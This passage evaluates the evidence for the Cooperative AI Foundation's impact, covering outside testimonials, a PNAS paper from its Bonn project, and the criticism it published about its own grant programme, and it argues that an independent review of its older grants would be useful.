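Some outsiders have provided narrower favourable evidence. In *Reflections from the Cooperative AI Summer School 2025*, Chacon-Chamorro (2025) describes "a week of cooperation, learning, and shared curiosity". She is independent of CAIF's staff, but people who write about a course they attended tend to be those who liked it. Impact Academy India used part of CAIF's online curriculum in its own course on AI safety careers, which is slightly stronger evidence because it could have chosen other material. The journal PNAS accepted a paper from CAIF's project at the University of Bonn on how groups of learning agents come to cooperate. This is good evidence of that paper's quality, but it doesn't show that any AI developer has used the research.

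The partners in the 2026 funding call evidently also thought CAIF was worth working with, but they had their own reasons for funding the subject and have not published an assessment of CAIF's earlier grants.

The most useful criticism seems to have come from applicants and reviewers, and it is public mainly because CAIF described the problems when it changed its grant programme. CAIF was unusually frank for a charity, admitting that it had failed to attract enough good proposals and that nobody had been directly accountable for some of its decisions. This frankness makes its other reports somewhat more believable, but CAIF still chose which criticisms to publish.

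The shortage of outside reviews is not a sign that CAIF has failed, since a charity with one main donor has little need to persuade the public, and Macroscopic may have evaluated CAIF privately. But CAIF now wants to broaden its funding, and a new donor would have to rely largely on CAIF's own account of its results. An independent review of its older grants would help. The Carnegie Mellon and Oxford projects began in 2021 and were due to end by 2025, so a reviewer could now ask what they produced and whether the researchers would have done the work without CAIF.
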